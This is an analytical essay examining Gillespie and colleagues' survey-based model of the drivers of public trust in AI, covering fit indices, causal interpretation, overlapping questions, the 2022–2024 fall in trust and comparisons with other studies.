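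Feeling close to others through new technologies is one of the strongest predictors of trust in AI, but it has no counterpart among the four pathways. People who reported this feeling trusted AI more in every country, with coefficients from .19 to .40. The researchers suggest that a sense of belonging with other users makes people feel safe with the technology. Alternatively, people who enjoy technology may answer any question about it favorably.

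In the table, Finnish users ranked seventh of the twelve for trust and Japanese users third, but Gillespie and colleagues, who surveyed the same countries at about the same time, found that Finland and Japan were the two least trusting. Excluding people who used none of the technologies may explain some of the difference. The way of counting may also explain some of it, because Gillespie's percentages include only people who chose an answer above the neutral midpoint. A country where many people choose the midpoint therefore gets a low percentage but a middling average. Japanese answers varied less than those of any other country in the twelve-country survey, which would fit this explanation.

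As a policy, Gillespie and colleagues recommend investing in AI training and literacy. They found that people with more AI literacy trusted AI more and engaged with it more critically, for instance by checking its output. Critical engagement is the better argument for training, because people who know how to check AI's answers can rely on the good ones and reject the bad ones.

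## How strong the evidence for the model is

The coefficients mean little unless the model matches the answers people gave. To check the match, researchers compare the correlations in the data with those the model implies, and summarise the differences in fit indices. Gillespie's team reported four for the 2023 model, which used answers from 17,134 people:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) and the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) were both .93. They measure how much better the model does than one in which no two answers are related. A perfect score is 1, and researchers usually want at least .90, or .95 if they are strict.
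- The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) was .06. This is roughly the typical gap between a correlation in the data and the one the model implies. Researchers usually accept anything under about .08.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) was .04. It measures misfit with an allowance for the model's complexity, and researchers usually accept anything under about .06.

The fit is therefore acceptable, though the first two indices miss the strict standard.

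### Fit and the direction of the arrows

Good fit mainly shows that the questions group together as the team expected. For example, people's answers about safeguards are more similar to each other than to their answers about risks. Good fit provides little evidence about which attitude leads to which.

In the 2025 survey, belief in safeguards correlated with trust at .67. A model with only these two attitudes, and an arrow from safeguards to trust, would give the arrow a coefficient of .67 and reproduce the correlation perfectly. A model with the arrow reversed would fit equally well. So would a model in which a general liking for AI raises both attitudes and neither affects the other, as long as liking has a coefficient of about .82 with each (.82 × .82 ≈ .67). The full model has many more variables, but reversing some of its arrows could still leave the fit unchanged.

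Causation in the reverse direction is quite plausible here. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year without problems may assume that the rules must be adequate. She can assume this without knowing what the rules are, and most people in the survey knew of none.

In a methodological appendix to the 2025 study, Gillespie and colleagues warn that causality "cannot and should not be inferred", because people reported their own attitudes at a single point in time. But they present the model in causal language, so a reader who skipped the appendix would reasonably think that they had measured causes. They call the predictors "drivers", write of their "influence", and say that a larger number means a stronger effect. They explain the coefficient between trust and acceptance as the rise in acceptance to expect "if trust increases by one standard deviation". The University of Queensland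 also describes the institutional pathway as having "the strongest influence on trust" in the 2023 study.

### Why 84% may flatter the model

The drivers explain 84% of the variance in trust, but this figure is high partly because it refers to the underlying attitude, after the model has removed the noise in individual answers. The drivers would predict the answers themselves less well.

A more serious problem is that some questions about the drivers resemble questions about trust. The model's trust outcome includes perceived trustworthiness, and the 2023 questions on trustworthiness covered AI's positive impact and safety, which are close to two of the drivers, expected benefits and the adequacy of safeguards. In 2025, Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether AI systems are ethically sound, which includes being fair, and whether people expected AI to increase fairness. The first question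 counts towards trust and the second towards expected benefits. A person who thinks that AI treats people fairly will probably agree with both, and this will appear in the model as a link between benefits and trust.

People also answered every question in one sitting. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, and others are in a good mood about technology that day. Either effect pushes a person's answers on different subjects in the same direction.

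The published results do not show how much of the 84% comes from overlap, which is an inference from the wording of the questions. It probably does not explain everything. Suppose that a general liking for AI correlates at .6 with both belief in safeguards and trust. Among people who like AI equally, the correlation between safeguards and trust would then be

(.67 − .6 × .6) / (1 − .6²) ≈ .48

The link is still substantial. It would disappear only if liking correlated at about .82 with both variables, and the survey would then hardly be measuring separate attitudes.

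### The model in 47 countries

Gillespie and colleagues estimated the model again in 2025, using answers from 46,524 people. It fitted slightly better on three of the four indices (CFI .94, TLI .94, RMSEA .03) and slightly worse on the other (SRMR .07). The predictors explained 79% of the variance in trust and 72% of the variance in acceptance.

The team had changed several measures besides widening the range of institutions in the institutional driver. The knowledge driver now included AI training, the ability to use AI tools, and the short test of which common technologies use AI. The team had also shortened the questionnaires on trust and trustworthiness, and replaced the versions about public safety and recommender systems with one about generative AI.

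The 2023 model had no direct arrows from the drivers to acceptance, so any link between them had to pass through trust. The 2025 model adds direct arrows. The two models can be compared by multiplying each driver's coefficient for trust by the coefficient from trust to acceptance (.87 in 2023 and .43 in 2025), then adding the direct coefficient if there is one. For the institutional driver in 2025, this gives .62 × .43 + .17 ≈ .44.

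| Driver | To trust, 2023 | To trust, 2025 | Directly to acceptance, 2025 | Total to acceptance, 2023 | Total to acceptance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | .50 | .62 | .17 | .44 | .44 |
| Motivational | .37 | .23 | .22 | .32 | .32 |
| Uncertainty | −.14 | −.08 | −.05 | −.12 | −.08 |
| Knowledge | .12 | .11 | .12 | .10 | .17 |

The totals for the two largest drivers are the same in both years, despite new countries and revised questions. The smaller two 

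switched order, with knowledge overtaking concern about risks.

The role of trust changed much more. In 2025, about 61% of the institutional driver's total link to acceptance passed through trust, compared with only about 31% of the motivational driver's. People who expect benefits from AI apparently tend to accept it even if they trust it no more than others do. This would help explain why 72% of people accepted AI at least moderately when only 46% were willing to trust it. For example, an employee might welcome software that drafts her emails but still read every draft before sending it.

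Gillespie and colleagues describe trust as a central mechanism through which the other drivers affect acceptance. This is a fair description of the institutional pathway, if the arrows are causal, but a poor one of the motivational pathway. The 2023 model could not have shown the difference because its only path from expected benefits to acceptance ran through trust.

The team regards the similar results as evidence that the model is robust. The results are good evidence that the institutional driver's lead was not a fluke of the first sample, but weaker evidence that the lead is real, because the same researchers used the same kind of online panel and many similar questions. If overlapping questions inflated the institutional coefficient in 2022, they could easily have done so again in 2024.

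### Does the model hold in every country?

The University of Queensland says the pathways "hold for all countries surveyed" in the 2023 study, but the full report gives much less support for this than the statement suggests. It gives results for all 17 countries combined and for a re-run on five Western countries, but no separate coefficients for the other twelve. Gillespie's team may have checked each country, since samples of about 1,000 people would have been large enough, but readers cannot see whether the pathways are as strong in Japan as in India.

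Pooling countries can also inflate the link between safeguards and trust, because people tend to trust AI more in countries where they have more faith in safeguards. This effect seems small. If individuals' scores for safeguards and for trust both have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, Gillespie and colleagues' published country averages for 2025 imply that differences between countries make up only about a tenth of the variation in each. Removing those differences would lower the correlation from .67 to about .64. The link must therefore exist within the typical country, though it could still be weak in some.

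### Falling trust from 2022 to 2024

If the drivers cause trust, trust should fall when they worsen. The 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024 allow a rough test. Gillespie and colleagues found that average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 out of 7, and the share of people willing to rely on it fell from 52% to 43%. Yet the average rating of safeguards stayed at 4.0 out of 7, knowledge stayed at 2.6 out of 5, and concern about risks rose only from 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5.

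Rounding hides some of the change. Averaged across the 17 countries, the score for safeguards fell by .08 points and the score for risks rose by .18. The table below shows these changes multiplied by the 2023 coefficients, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points on seven-point scales and 1 point on five-point scales. It treats the change in safeguards as a change in the whole institutional driver.

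| Driver | Change in points | Change in standard deviations | Coefficient | Predicted change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | −.08 | −.05 | .50 | −.03 |
| Concern about risks | +.18 | +.18 | −.14 | −.03 |
| Knowledge | +.05 | +.05 | .12 | +.01 |
| Total | | | | −.05 |

Reliance actually fell by about 0.2 of a standard deviation, so these changes account for roughly a quarter of the fall. The 2025 coefficients give nearly the same result.

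Expected benefits are unlikely to explain the rest. They would have had to fall by about 0.4 points on the five-point scale, but Gillespie and colleagues found no change in most countries and only small rises or falls in five. Confidence in organisations is a better candidate, because the team published no trend for it. But if it has the same weight as safeguards in the institutional driver, it would have had to fall by about half a standard deviation in two years, which is a large drop.

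The model fits some countries better than others. In Germany, reliance fell from 4.2 to 3.6 as the rating of safeguards fell from 4.1 to 3.7 and concern about risks rose from 3.0 to 3.4. The model predicts a fall from these changes, but only about half as large. In Brazil, reliance fell just as far, from 5.0 to 4.4, while the rating of safeguards did not change and knowledge rose from 2.5 to 3.0. The model would have predicted a tiny increase in trust there.

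Across all 17 countries, the correlation between the change in opinion of the safeguards and the change in reliance is only about .30, and without South Korea it is .06. With so few countries and such heavily rounded scores, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The country averages for the two measures in a single year are very closely correlated, but countries where opinion of the safeguards improved did not reliably become more trusting.

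Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people relied on AI less because they had used it more and learned its limits. This is plausible, since the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% over the period. But the model omits this kind of experience, as none of its four drivers measures how well AI has performed for the respondent. Another possible explanation is that people became more worried. The share who felt worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%, while concern about specific risks changed much less. Brazil had one of the largest rises in worry and one of the largest falls in reliance, but worry also rose sharply in Estonia and Finland, where reliance hardly changed.

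The team surveyed different people each year, so the data cannot show whether the people who lost faith in safeguards also lost trust. Surveying the same people repeatedly could show this, and which attitude changed first. Still, trust rose in five countries from 2020 to 2022 and then fell across the 17 countries, while belief in safeguards hardly changed on average, so something else probably caused the changes in trust.

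### Evidence from other researchers

Survey questions about trust in institutions overlap much less with questions about AI when they don't mention AI. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analysed telephone interviews that the Pew Research Center conducted with 32,330 adults in 20 economies between December 2019 and March 2020. Interviewers asked how much people trusted the government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders to do what is right for their country. They also asked whether AI had been mostly good or mostly bad for society, and 65% of those who chose one or the other said good.

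In Rice and Wu's analysis, each additional point of institutional trust on a four-point scale multiplied the odds of a favourable opinion of AI by 1.66, after adjustment for views of science, demographics and the economy in which people lived. A full point is a big difference, though, and an increase of one standard deviation would raise the chance of a favourable opinion from 65% to about 72%. This supports the institutional pathway but makes it look much weaker than it does in Gillespie's model. People's view of the effects of science was a slightly stronger predictor, with an odds ratio of 1.72, and all the predictors together explained only 14% of the variance in opinion.

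The two results are not directly comparable. Confidence that a government will handle AI well should predict trust in AI better than confidence in the government generally, and a choice between "good" and "bad" is a crude measure. But the gap between 14% and 84% is so wide that similarity between the questions may well account for some of it.

Rice and Wu also ran their analysis separately in each economy, and institutional trust was a statistically significant predictor in 17 of the 20. The exceptions were India, South Korea and Taiwan. India and South Korea are in Gillespie's 2023 study, so there is some reason to doubt that the pathways hold in every country. But the link was positive in all three, and 84.5% of Indians already had a favourable opinion, which left little variation to explain. The Pew survey did not ask about the benefits people expected from AI, their specific concerns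 or their knowledge of it, so its data cannot be used to test whether the institutional pathway is the strongest.

Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, studied a more demanding kind of trust. They used a 2023 survey that asked 30,994 people in 35 countries whether they would use an AI companion, discuss a minor mental health problem with a chatbot, let AI teach their child, or let an AI doctor diagnose them. People were most willing to accept the companion and least willing to accept the AI doctor. But in Gillespie's surveys, healthcare was the most trusted use of AI, perhaps because people imagined AI helping their doctor rather than replacing her.

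Trust in online information was the strongest predictor of willingness in all four roles. It resembles the institutional pathway, because people seem to judge AI partly by its surroundings, but it is not the same as confidence in institutions or knowledge of AI. Optimism about one's own future had a weaker but consistent link with willingness, which loosely fits the motivational pathway. Anxiety was linked to willingness only for teaching and mental health. This weakly supports the uncertainty pathway, because the survey measured general anxiety rather than concern about AI.

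Yankouskaya and colleagues also found that, after adjustment for these predictors, countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points. In Gillespie's model, adjusting for the four drivers almost eliminates the difference between country groups. Her drivers may capture reasons countries differ that optimism and anxiety do not. Or they may absorb the differences because they partly measure how much people like AI.

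The wider literature supports the institutional pathway more than the knowledge pathway, but in general terms. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and concluded that trust in institutions can stand in for confidence in AI systems. A patient, for example, may trust a diagnostic system because she trusts the health service that uses it. They also concluded that support for AI depends on cultural meanings and ethical concerns as well as on knowledge and technological literacy.

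Agreement among so many studies is only partly reassuring, because most of them have the same weakness as Gillespie's. Biały and colleagues found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while only 12.4% used survey experiments, which can test what changes people's minds by varying what they read.
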